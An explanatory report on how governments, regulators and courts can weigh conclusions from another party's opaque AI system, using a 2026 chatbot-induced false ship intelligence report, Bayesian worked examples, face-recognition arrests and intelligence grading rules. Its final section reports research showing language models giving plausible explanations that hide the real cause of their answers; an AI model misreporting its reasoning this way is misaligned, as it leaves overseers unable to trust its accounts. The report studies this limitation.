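# Relying on conclusions from another party's AI system that you cannot inspect

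## What has to be true before another party's AI can be believed

A government, regulator or court sometimes has to act on a conclusion from somebody else's AI system. For example, an ally's software might pick a ship out of cargo records, or a prosecutor's program might match a face. The recipient gets the conclusion, usually with a page or two of supporting text, but never sees the system. Part of this problem is old, since intelligence services have long passed on reports without naming the informant, and courts have long heard experts whose methods no juror could repeat. AI adds to the problem because its mistakes can be hard for a human reader to anticipate, and because its prose reads equally well whether it is right or wrong.

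In this report, an assessment is a conclusion about the world that an AI system produced or largely shaped, and that someone passes on for others to act on. The partner is the state, agency, company or litigant that runs the system and sends the assessment. A partner can be an adversary, such as an opponent in a lawsuit. The relying party is the coalition member, regulator or court that receives the assessment and must decide whether to act on it. A system is opaque if the relying party cannot examine it because it is secret, because nobody understands how it works, or both.

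### The Chinese ship report of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported this for CNN on 18 September, citing four sources. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. The officials found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to the extract of CNN's text reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

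Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the steps. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The formatting may have done as much damage as the original error, because a raw chatbot answer invites doubt. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

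CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not comment. The public evidence consists of accounts from four anonymous people, which support the claim that the chatbot got the cargo wrong but do not establish why.

All of this happened inside one military, so the officials who went back to the report could find the analyst and could presumably ask for the manifest, the question and the answer. A foreign government with the same report would have had only the formatted text and the reputation of the command that sent it. It could not have searched American signals intelligence, and *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 study of how AI affects alliances, notes that partners are often reluctant to share sensitive intelligence even in ordinary joint operations. The command's reputation would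 not have helped much either, because different American organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, according to the CNN reporting that Schuler summarizes, and no single standard exists for verifying what the systems produce.

Even American legislators have had to ask by letter for information about their own military's use of AI. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to the reported incidents, and warned that such errors could weaken international partners' trust in US intelligence (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). At the end of October, two senior House Democrats requested a closed-door White House briefing on AI use and record-keeping, and listed the ship among their examples of misuse (Wilkinson, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House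 duo*, 2026).

### Secrecy, and workings that nobody understands

A system can be opaque just because its owner hides it. A customs agency's rules for choosing which containers to open might be simple enough for any clerk to follow, but the agency keeps them secret from smugglers. Someone who knows the rules could explain exactly why they selected a given container. The only obstacle is the agency's unwillingness to share them, which a law, a promise of confidentiality or a trusted intermediary can sometimes overcome.

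Other systems are opaque to everyone, including their owners. A large neural network turns input into output through billions of numbers that were set by training rather than by a person. The owner can print out every one of them and still be unable to explain why a particular manifest led to a particular verdict. Asking a chatbot for its reasons is of limited help, because the explanation is more output from the same process and may not match the calculation behind the original answer. Even a model that anyone can download is opaque in this way, and a classified military language model is secret as well. A relying party that mistakes this opacity for secrecy can use all its bargaining power to get access to such a system and still not learn what it needed to know.

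Most relying parties start with neither black-box nor white-box access to the other party's AI system. Black-box access lets a party only question the system and see its answers, while white-box access lets it examine the system's internal parameters, code, training data and records. (Writers also call a system "a black box" when nobody can explain it, which is a separate use of the phrase.) With black-box access, a relying party can at least count errors on cases where it knows the answer, and for many decisions an error count is more useful than an explanation. White-box access removes the secrecy but leaves some of the system's workings unexplained, though the records alone can settle factual questions such as which version ran and what the analyst typed.

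There is some disagreement about whether opacity leads people to trust AI conclusions too little or too much. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility that leaders will lack confidence in systems they cannot explain, which would make joint decisions harder. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread through sensors and intelligence systems may instead give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The Chinese ship is only one case, but it fits the concern about false confidence much better, because distrust of AI could not protect officials while they were unaware that AI had shaped the report.

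### An invented ship, with numbers

The real episode has too many gaps to calculate with. So suppose instead that a partner's AI reports that a certain freighter carries prohibited cargo. The partner will not let anyone see the system. It asks a coalition member to board the freighter at sea. It sends the same assessment to a regulator with power over the shipping company, and some months later a prosecutor offers it in court against the ship's owner. Three figures describe the situation:

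- The prior probability is 1%. Before the assessment arrives, the relying party believes that one in a hundred ships like this one (same route, same type, similar owners) carries prohibited cargo.
- The detection rate is 90%. This is the share of true cases that a system reports as true: of 100 ships that do carry prohibited cargo, the system flags 90 and misses 10.
- The false-alarm rate is 2%. This is the share of false cases that a system wrongly reports as true: of 100 clean ships, it flags 2.

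The 90% is the share of guilty ships that the system flags, which is easy to mistake for the probability that this freighter is guilty. That probability depends on all three numbers and is far lower. The detection and false-alarm rates also come from the partner, who wants the ship boarded.

### Five claims the recipient takes on trust

A relying party that acts on the assessment accepts five claims, whether or not anyone has spelled them out:

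1. The inputs were genuine.
2. The system that the partner named is the one that ran.
3. It ran in the way the partner describes.
4. It is reliable on questions of this kind.
5. The partner passed on the result faithfully, without selecting.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold.

The system's inputs have to be genuine and current. A commercial rival of the freighter's owner could forge a cargo manifest and plant it where the partner's agencies collect documents. The named system would reason correctly from the manifest that the ship was carrying prohibited goods, and the partner would forward that conclusion honestly, but the hold would actually be full of tractor parts. States can forge more convincingly than shipping companies, and *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* predicts that adversaries will use AI for deception campaigns against an alliance's command. Inputs can also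 be bad without forgery, when old data passes for current data. The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran, though IANS cautions that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

A more ordinary problem is that the conclusion may come from a different system than the one named. Suppose the partner attributes the assessment to its tested cargo-analysis software, but that software was down for maintenance and an analyst used a general chatbot instead. The chatbot might be just as good, and it might be right about the freighter, but the 90% and 2% figures apply only to the cargo-analysis software, and the relying party has none for the chatbot. The American episode came close to this. Readers would naturally assume that a report in the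 standard format was an analyst's work by the usual methods, and officials learned otherwise only when aircraft were already in the air.

The partner may also run the right software on a true manifest but use it differently from the way it describes. Suppose that, under the stated procedure, the analyst asks what the cargo is and a colleague reviews every alarm. The analyst may instead have asked the software to list any items that could serve a weapons program, which many ordinary goods could. Or someone may have lowered the score at which the software raises an alarm, because a slow month had turned up nothing. A lower threshold flags more guilty ships and more innocent ones, so the partner's stated detection and false alarm rates no longer apply.

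An AI system can be unreliable even when everyone involved behaves well. The partner may have measured its rates in its own waters, on container ships with typed English manifests, while the freighter carries loose cargo under a handwritten manifest in another language. Software that worked very well in those tests may do poorly on this freighter, and the partner may not know it. Published accounts suggest that the American failure was mostly one of reliability, since the chatbot was apparently given real intelligence and still got the cargo wrong. Nobody outside the US government can tell whether it was generally bad at reading manifests or made an isolated mistake.

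Selective reporting is probably the hardest failure to notice, because every page the relying party receives can be authentic. Suppose the partner runs the software five times with slightly different wording, gets one alarm, and forwards only that run. A single run has a 2% chance of raising an alarm on a clean ship. If the runs err independently, the chance of at least one alarm in five is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Runs of the same software on the same manifest tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the real figure would be somewhere between 2% and 10%. A partner might also leave out a caveat, or report only the ships that sail under a rival's flag.

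People can pass on a result inaccurately without bad intent. CNN wrote that officials investigated an analyst's report and discovered the AI's part in it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within a day, credited the discovery to an analyst. The change took only one retelling, and it is hard to see who would gain from it.

All five claims have to be true. A relying party that is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77% sure of all five, since 0.95⁵ is roughly 0.77. The partner's error rates measure only reliability. A forged manifest or a withheld run adds false alarms that the 2% figure doesn't include.

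Evidence for one claim also does little to support the others. Proof that a named program ran gives no reason to trust the manifest, and a good record of past accuracy doesn't show that the partner forwarded the results of every run. Inspecting the hold would settle the matter without any of the five claims, but it may require boarding the ship, which is what the relying party is trying to decide whether to do.

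### What each relying party can demand, and how fast it must decide

The coalition member has the least power to compel disclosure and the least time. The freighter is moving, and the decision may be due in hours. No court or statute obliges an allied government to open its files, so the coalition member can only ask, or decline to take part. The option to decline gives it leverage when the partner needs its ships, its ports or the legitimacy of a joint operation. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI will shorten the time for such bargaining by speeding up combat, and that loose coalitions will cope worse than treaty alliances, which have standing institutions and more trust. Some members will also lack specialists who could interpret anything the partner discloses.

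The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, has said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its own intelligence. A coalition member often does have an excuse, because someone else holds the material it would need to verify the intelligence, but that does not make boarding the ship any safer.

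A regulator usually has weeks or months, and if the company that runs the system operates under its jurisdiction, the regulator may be able to demand test results and records or make a license depend on them. That power is much weaker outside its jurisdiction. It is no use against a foreign intelligence agency, and it can fail against a private developer too, as it did for regulators who had no access to Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in 2026. In the freighter case, the regulator could order the shipping company to produce its cargo records but might still be unable to learn how the partner's software read them.

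Courts are the slowest of the three, but only they can exclude the evidence. A court doesn't need to inspect the partner's system to protect itself, because the side that offers the assessment has to justify its use. If the partner prefers to keep its system secret, the prosecutor may lose the assessment. Judges vary in how readily they exclude evidence, as seen in the European litigation over messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that French police penetrated by a secret method. The court also has to consider the freighter's owner, who hardly figures in the coalition member's decision at sea. The owner is in the courtroom, stands to lose the ship or go to prison, and will want to know what the software did.

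## How strong the conclusion must be for the use planned

The coalition member, the regulator and the court have the same assessment of the same freighter but want to use it for very different things. Asking the next port to open some containers might delay the owner by a day. An armed boarding can get people killed, and a conviction can mean the owner loses the ship and spends years in prison. An assessment that is more than enough to justify the port inspection may fall far short of justifying the boarding. So a relying party has to work out how probable the assessment makes the claim, and how probable the claim must be to justify the risks of the action.

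### From error rates to a probability

At a prior of 1%, 100 out of 10,000 ships like the freighter would carry prohibited cargo and 9,900 would not. The partner's system would flag 90 of the 100, along with 198 (2%) of the 9,900 clean ships. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, about 31%, would be correct. Most of the flagged ships would be clean because clean ships greatly outnumber those carrying prohibited cargo.

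The likelihood ratio is a quicker route to the same answer. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 45 gives 45 to 99, and 45 / (45 + 99) is again about 31%.

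The relying party can often estimate the prior without the partner's help, for example from its own customs seizures on the route. But the right prior depends on how the freighter came to the partner's attention. If the system scanned every ship in the region, the prior is the share of those ships that carry such cargo, which may be far below 1%. If an informant had already named the freighter, the prior is higher, but the relying party has to avoid counting the tip twice, because the partner may have fed it to the system.

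### The chance that the report would have come anyway

The ratio of 45 is correct only if the partner never reports an alarm that its system didn't raise. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the partner would have sent this report whatever its system found, perhaps because it wanted the ship stopped for its own reasons. The probability of receiving the report is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.905 if the freighter is carrying prohibited cargo, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069 if it is clean. The ratio falls from 45 to about 13, and the probability of prohibited cargo falls from 31% to about 12%.

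Distrust that sounds mild does a lot of damage here because 5% is more than double the system's own false-alarm rate. Most false reports would now come from the partner's conduct rather than the software.

To see the general limit, write d for the probability that the report would come regardless, h for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

likelihood ratio = [d + (1 − d) × h] / [d + (1 − d) × f]

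The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the denominator can't be smaller than d. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/d, however accurate the system is. If d is 5%, the limit is 20, which would raise the 1% prior to at most about 17%.

Reducing d is therefore often more useful than asking for better software. In the example, if the partner cut its false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the ratio would rise from 13 to about 17. Halving d instead would raise it to about 20.

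A partner acting in good faith can still have a high d. A forged manifest, a leading question or a habit of forwarding only the most alarming run can each produce a report regardless of what is in the hold.

Forensic scientists ran into the same limit with DNA. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, distinguished two ways in which a laboratory can report a match with the wrong person. Two people may happen to share a profile, which has a random match probability (RMP). Or the laboratory may report a match between profiles that actually differ, for instance after switching samples, which has a false positive probability (FPP). If the laboratory always reports true matches, then:

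likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

This is the ship formula with a detection rate of 100%, RMP in place of f, and FPP in place of d. The ratio can't exceed 1/FPP.

In one published example, police find a suspect by searching a large DNA database and have almost no other evidence, so the prior odds that the suspect left the sample are 1 to 1,000. One person in a billion has the matching profile. If laboratory error were impossible, the match would raise the odds to a million to one. With a false positive probability of 1 in 10,000, the odds are only 10 to 1, and with a probability of 1 in 100, they are 1 to 10.

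Errors in interpreting DNA evidence have sent people to prison. An Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993, partly because of a DNA match, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had misread a mixture of two people's DNA as one person's, and he was not released until 1997.

Thompson and colleagues observed that many courts refused to admit a DNA match without statistics on how likely a coincidental match was, but no court had rejected one for lack of sound data on false positives. They blamed this partly on the mistaken belief that a 1% false positive rate makes a reported match 99% certain. A relying party makes the same mistake if it takes the partner's 2% false-alarm rate to mean that the freighter is 98% likely to be guilty. Like the courts, it also overlooks a source of error if it studies the software's error rates but never asks how the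 partner decides which reports to send.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Acting makes sense when the expected loss from holding back is greater than the expected loss from going ahead. If p is the probability of prohibited cargo, that means p × (cost of failing to act) must exceed (1 − p) × (cost of acting wrongly). Rearranged, the rule is to act only if:

odds that the claim is true > cost of acting wrongly / cost of failing to act

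Thompson and colleagues borrow a rule of this form from the legal scholar Richard Friedman to decide when a jury should convict.

Suppose the coalition member puts the harm from letting prohibited cargo through at 100 units and the harm from boarding a clean ship at 300, because sailors could die and the ship's home country could retaliate. It should board only if the odds that the ship carries prohibited cargo are better than 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Inspecting a clean ship in port does 5 units of harm, so the odds for that need only exceed 1 to 20, or about 5%. At 12%, the coalition member should inspect the ship, but the probability is far too low to justify boarding. The same is true at 31%, the probability it would accept if it trusted the partner completely.

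The 75% threshold is too low if the port inspection is available. Suppose an inspection would find the cargo four times in five. Choosing inspection over boarding then risks an expected 20 units if the ship is guilty and saves 295 if it is clean, so boarding requires odds of guilt of about 15 to 1, or a 94% probability. If the freighter is heading straight for the buyer's own port, nobody will inspect it there and the threshold goes back to 75%.

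Under this rule, a 12% probability would justify boarding if the loss from missing the cargo were a few thousand units instead of 100, as it might be for a nuclear weapon. Someone who wants the ship stopped can work this out too, and so has an incentive to allege the most dangerous cargo that is still believable. A relying party that lowers its threshold because the alleged cargo is dangerous should therefore also raise its estimate of d.

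### The thresholds that institutions use

In common-law countries, a civil claim usually succeeds if it is more likely true than not. That means odds of just over 1 to 1, which is what the cost rule gives if a mistake against either side is equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally avoid giving a number. Thompson and colleagues use two possible figures to interpret evidence, but do not propose them for actual trials. The first comes from William Blackstone's maxim that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent suffers, which implies odds of at least 10 to 1. The second comes from Thomas Starkie, who put the number of guilty at ninety-nine and whom the US Supreme Court has quoted with apparent approval.

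For each use of the freighter assessment, the table gives the likelihood ratio that would be enough by itself, starting from the 1% prior. The last column gives the 1/d limit. If the chance of a report regardless is higher than this limit, no system is accurate enough for that use.

| Use | Odds needed | Probability | Ratio needed | Highest tolerable d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port inspection | 1 to 20 | 5% | 5 | 20% |
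| Civil judgment | just over 1 to 1 | just over 50% | 99 | 1% |
| Boarding, if no port will inspect | 3 to 1 | 75% | 297 | 0.3% |
| Conviction, Blackstone's figure | 10 to 1 | 91% | 990 | 0.1% |
| Conviction, Starkie's figure | 99 to 1 | 99% | 9,801 | 0.01% |

To convict on the assessment alone, even at Blackstone's figure, a court would have to believe there was less than one chance in a thousand that the foreign intelligence agency would have sent the report anyway. It is hard to imagine what could establish that. A prosecutor would need enough other evidence against the owner to raise the odds substantially before the court considers the assessment.

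Intelligence agencies use separate scales for probability and confidence. Readers often confuse the two, and neither specifies when a commander should act. Under the US directive on analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, based on the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgment. "High confidence" therefore does not mean "90% probable", and an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. The claim about the freighter, at 12%, would be "very unlikely" in the American terms, although a partner's alarm usually doesn't give that impression.

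Police rules on face recognition treat a match as a lead, which can start an inquiry but can't justify an arrest. They usually don't use numbers. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a match "a strong clue, and nothing more", which the ACLU of Minnesota quotes alongside a similar Detroit rule from 2019. Under a policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the standard American police must meet for an arrest or a search warrant.

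Base rates are a good reason for such rules. The St. Louis area's system searches more than 250,000 mug shots. If it wrongly matched only one innocent face in 10,000, a single search would return about 25 innocent people, and the culprit might not be in the database.

### How well "lead only" rules hold

Some US police departments have arrested people on the strength of a face recognition match alone. For The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition and obtained records from 40. Records from only 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. In 15 of those 23, police had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

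These figures count departments where the practice occurred, not the share of arrests involving it, and departments that keep and release good records may not be typical. Still, the practice turned up in nearly two thirds of the departments whose records could reveal it, so it is not a rare lapse. In January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests after face matches. By June 2026, the number was over a dozen, according to the CBS News report *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

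Officers sometimes look for corroboration in evidence that the match has already influenced. After an assault on a security guard near St. Louis, a detective ran a blurry image of a hooded, masked man through facial recognition software and settled on one of the results, Christopher Gatlin. Under local policy, results "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Police then showed photographs to the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the case.

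The psychologist Gary Wells told The Post that a lineup can effectively trick a witness in this situation, because the software may have picked someone who looks a lot like the culprit. A lookalike would probably get chosen whether guilty or not, so the witness's choice has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A second AI system that reads the freighter's manifest may add just as little evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

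The limit also fails when the person who could enforce it never learns about the match. In a Cleveland murder case, police applied for a search warrant without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge suppressed the evidence, and prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a warrant application left out both the image's poor quality and license plate data suggesting that the suspect's cars were not in the county. The report on the Chinese ship also left out the chatbot's role.

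Courts have begun to attach legal consequences to relying on a match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over his arrest for check fraud, which followed a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is right. The detective works in Florence, Kentucky, where, according to the complaint, department policy already treated matches as leads only. The Post had found four arrests there made without corroboration.

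Investigators can stay within the limit if they gather other evidence. In the cases arising from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, federal investigators used face recognition but also collected phone location data and social media posts, and obtained more than 1,200 convictions. In a settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongfully arrested, the city agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant. This rule is better than a warning that a match is only a lead, because a supervisor can check whether the evidence is in the file. For the freighter, the equivalent would be a boarding request that discloses the AI's role and separately lists any evidence that does not come from the AI's assessment.

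### Which guesses change the decision

The inputs to this calculation are guesses. Nobody knows what share of such ships carry prohibited cargo, the costs are in invented units, and d is a judgment about the partner's honesty and competence. A relying party that reported "11.7%" to its minister would therefore be misleading the minister. Rough inputs are often enough to make a decision, though, because it depends only on which side of a threshold the result falls.

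The next table gives the probability of prohibited cargo for a wide range of priors and values of d. It still uses the partner's figures of 90% and 2%, which hold only if the partner measured them on comparable ships.

| Prior | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 31% | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| 10% | 83% | 77% | 59% | 32% |
| 50% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 81% |

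No probability in the table reaches Starkie's 99% threshold for conviction, so a court that applies it doesn't need to argue about the inputs. With a prior of 1% or less, none reaches the 75% threshold for boarding either, whatever the relying party thinks of the partner. The port inspection is worthwhile everywhere in the two lower rows, and at a 1% prior it is worthwhile unless d is as high as 20%.

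The guesses matter most for boarding when the prior is around 10%. At that prior, boarding is justified if d is 1% but not if it is 5%, so a coalition member should spend its remaining hours on the partner's motives and procedures. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern for DNA. With prior odds of 2 to 1, a reported match was strong enough to meet both Blackstone's and Starkie's figures under every error rate they tried. With prior odds of 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, the verdict could depend on whether the laboratory's false positive probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

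The same test works for the harm estimates. At 12%, boarding would be justified only if the harm from boarding a clean ship were about 13 units instead of 300. People who disagree about whether that harm is 150 or 600 units therefore have no reason to disagree about whether to board.

A relying party that can't estimate the prior can also calculate how high it would have to be to justify acting. If the likelihood ratio is 13 and boarding requires odds of at least 3 to 1 that the ship carries prohibited cargo, boarding makes sense only if at least 19% of similar ships carry it. A customs officer may not know whether the true share is 0.5% or 2%, but still be quite sure that it is below 19%.

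## What to ask the partner to send with the conclusion

The coalition member cannot measure d, the chance that the partner would have sent the report whatever its system found, but it can ask for records that make d easier to judge. Intelligence services have rules for sending a report without revealing its source, for grading it, and for explaining how sure the writer is. Most of these rules can also apply to AI assessments, although they were written with human sources in mind.

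### Reports that arrive without their source

Under originator control, whoever supplies a piece of intelligence decides who else may see or use it. Markings on each report put this rule into effect. On American reports, ORCON means the originator controls any further release, NOFORN bars foreign readers, and REL TO is followed by the countries that may receive the report. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* describes the exchange behind these markings as barter. Each service shares some of what it collects to get material it couldn't collect itself, and it shares less when it fears misuse. Britain, for instance, reportedly narrowed what it shared with Washington about suspected drug-trafficking vessels while the rest of the relationship continued.

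In the freighter case, the coalition member would need the partner's permission to pass the assessment to the regulator, or to show it to another ally and ask whether that ally's similar report came from the same source. A rule that protects a source can therefore also stop recipients from noticing that they are all relying on the same one.

An intelligence service that wants to share a report more widely can write a tearline, a version without the source detail. *Tearline Production and Dissemination* is a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires a tearline to agree with the facts and judgments in the original, but lets writers leave out anything that identifies the source. Most threat reports under originator control must come with a tearline. American agencies must answer each other's urgent requests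 for one within 24 hours and justify any refusal.

Foreign allies have no comparable right. Corbett and Danoy (2022) interviewed former senior US intelligence officials for *Beyond NOFORN*, and one said that the United States has no policies for sharing information, only security policies with exceptions. American agencies generally have seven working days to answer a routine request for foreign release, and the freighter may have unloaded by then.

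Removing the source also removes most of the information a reader would use to judge it. The tearline directive restores a little of that information. When an unevaluated report names a specific American target, the tearline must state whether the source's credibility is "undetermined" or "potentially credible", and agencies must tell recipients if their view of the source later changes.

### The Admiralty code

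The Admiralty code is a more detailed grading system. British naval intelligence developed it in the Second World War, and NATO still uses a modified form. It gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the information in that report.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
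| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

Graders should set the letter and the number independently. A dependable informant who repeats an unlikely rumor might get B4, and a stranger whose story fits everything else the service knows might get F2.

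In practice, analysts find it hard to judge a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. The US Army researchers Baker, McKendry and Mace reported in 1968 that nearly nine in ten of the ratings they examined paired matching grades, such as B for reliability with 2 for credibility. When Michael Samet asked army intelligence officers in 1975 to turn the grades into probabilities, their answers for the same grade varied widely.

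Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu published two further experiments in 2023, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw every combination of letter and number and estimated how likely the information was to be accurate. The further apart the letter and number were, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each one was when the same item came up again. The samples were small, but the finding matters because mismatched grades are the only reason to have two scales.

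A grade of 2 is also hard to use in a calculation, because it means that the information is probably true given everything the grader knows, including how common smuggling is. A coalition member that starts from its own 1% prior and raises it because the partner wrote "2" may be counting the same background knowledge twice. It would do better to ask the partner how often the source has been right and wrong before.

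### What American analysts must explain

A reader can learn more from a written explanation than from a grade. The American rules on written explanations were shaped heavily by the intelligence failure over Iraq. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was one of those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of whether agencies express uncertainty properly, and the first version of the analytic standards followed in 2007.

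The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, which the director approved again in 2023. Analysts must give the basis for their confidence and the causes of their uncertainty, and may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. If the argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives and name developments that would change their minds.

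For the freighter, the main assumption might be that the manifest accurately describes the cargo. An obvious alternative is that the listed machine parts are for tractors, and a delivery address at a tractor factory would make that more likely. A partner could write this down without identifying anyone.

ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires an endnote for each source on which a judgment depends. Analysts describe whatever affects the source's quality, such as its age, access, motives and exposure to deception. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict each other. Sanitized copies should keep this information, but agencies may change or remove it when secrecy requires it.

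Two details of ICD 206 matter more now than they did when ODNI issued it in 2015. First, an agency must keep a record of any source that could disappear for at least a year, and one of the directive's examples is a chat session transcript. That example presumably meant conversations between people, but an analyst's exchange with a chatbot is just as easy to lose. Second, in a crisis an agency may send a report first and supply the full sourcing up to 30 days later, so a coalition member could board the freighter weeks before it receives the endnotes.

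### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and claimed to have worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him. It told the Americans that he disliked them and spoke no English, and gave them accounts of its interviews instead of access to him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) turned these accounts into almost 100 reports between early 2000 and September 2001, without vetting him itself. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the American belief in Iraq's mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on Curveball's claims.

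There were plenty of warnings about Curveball. The only American official known to have met him before the war, a doctor who saw him in May 2000, thought he had a hangover and noticed that he spoke good English. British intelligence told the CIA in 2002 that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, but still thought much of what he said was true. That autumn, a German officer told the head of the CIA's European division over lunch that Curveball might be making up his story.

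The doubts stayed mostly among the people who handled human sources. The CIA's weapons analysts found the technical detail convincing and defended Curveball. Senior officials later disagreed about whether anyone had warned them. After the doctor read a draft of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations and raised his concerns, a CIA manager replied by email that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". Powell described the trucks to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 and attributed the description to an eyewitness.

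Repetition made the claim look better supported than it was, because a reader who can't see where reports come from will naturally take 100 of them for a large body of evidence. Powell also cited other sources who seemed to confirm the story. One was a defector whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had linked the notice to his original report, so the report stayed in use. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted inventing it.

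Circular reporting happens when one source's claim reaches a reader by several routes and seems to come from several sources. Grade 1 of the Admiralty code, "confirmed by other sources", is worthless unless the grader knows that the sources are separate. In Curveball's case, the Germans knew the most about him, but the reports that carried his claims to the Americans, who had the most use for him, didn't include the Germans' doubts.

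### When the source is a model

An informant's grade is useful because the reasons for past success usually persist. A dockworker who has been right about 40 shipments probably still has access to the docks and is still honest. But if the partner's software has been right about 40 cargoes of smuggled oil, it may have learned quirks of oil paperwork that don't help with machine parts. The partner may also have replaced the model since then under the same product name.

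A model can get worse as the world changes, even if nobody alters the model. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as new data drifted from the training data. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence office points out that language models can also produce different outputs from the same input and may invent their sources. Colleagues would stop trusting a human analyst who worked like that. Calling a model "usually reliable" therefore means little unless the partner also states which version, what kind of question and what kind of document the rating applies to.

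It may not even be clear what the letter in a grade describes. If the partner grades the freighter assessment B2, the B could refer to the person who supplied the manifest, the software that read it, the analyst who ran the software or the agency that sent the result, and these can deserve very different grades.

Asking a language model how it reached a conclusion is a poor way to test that conclusion, because the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 2023 Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Models have improved enormously since then, but better-written explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. If an analyst's leading question had caused the alarm about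 the freighter, the software might still explain it by citing the manifest.

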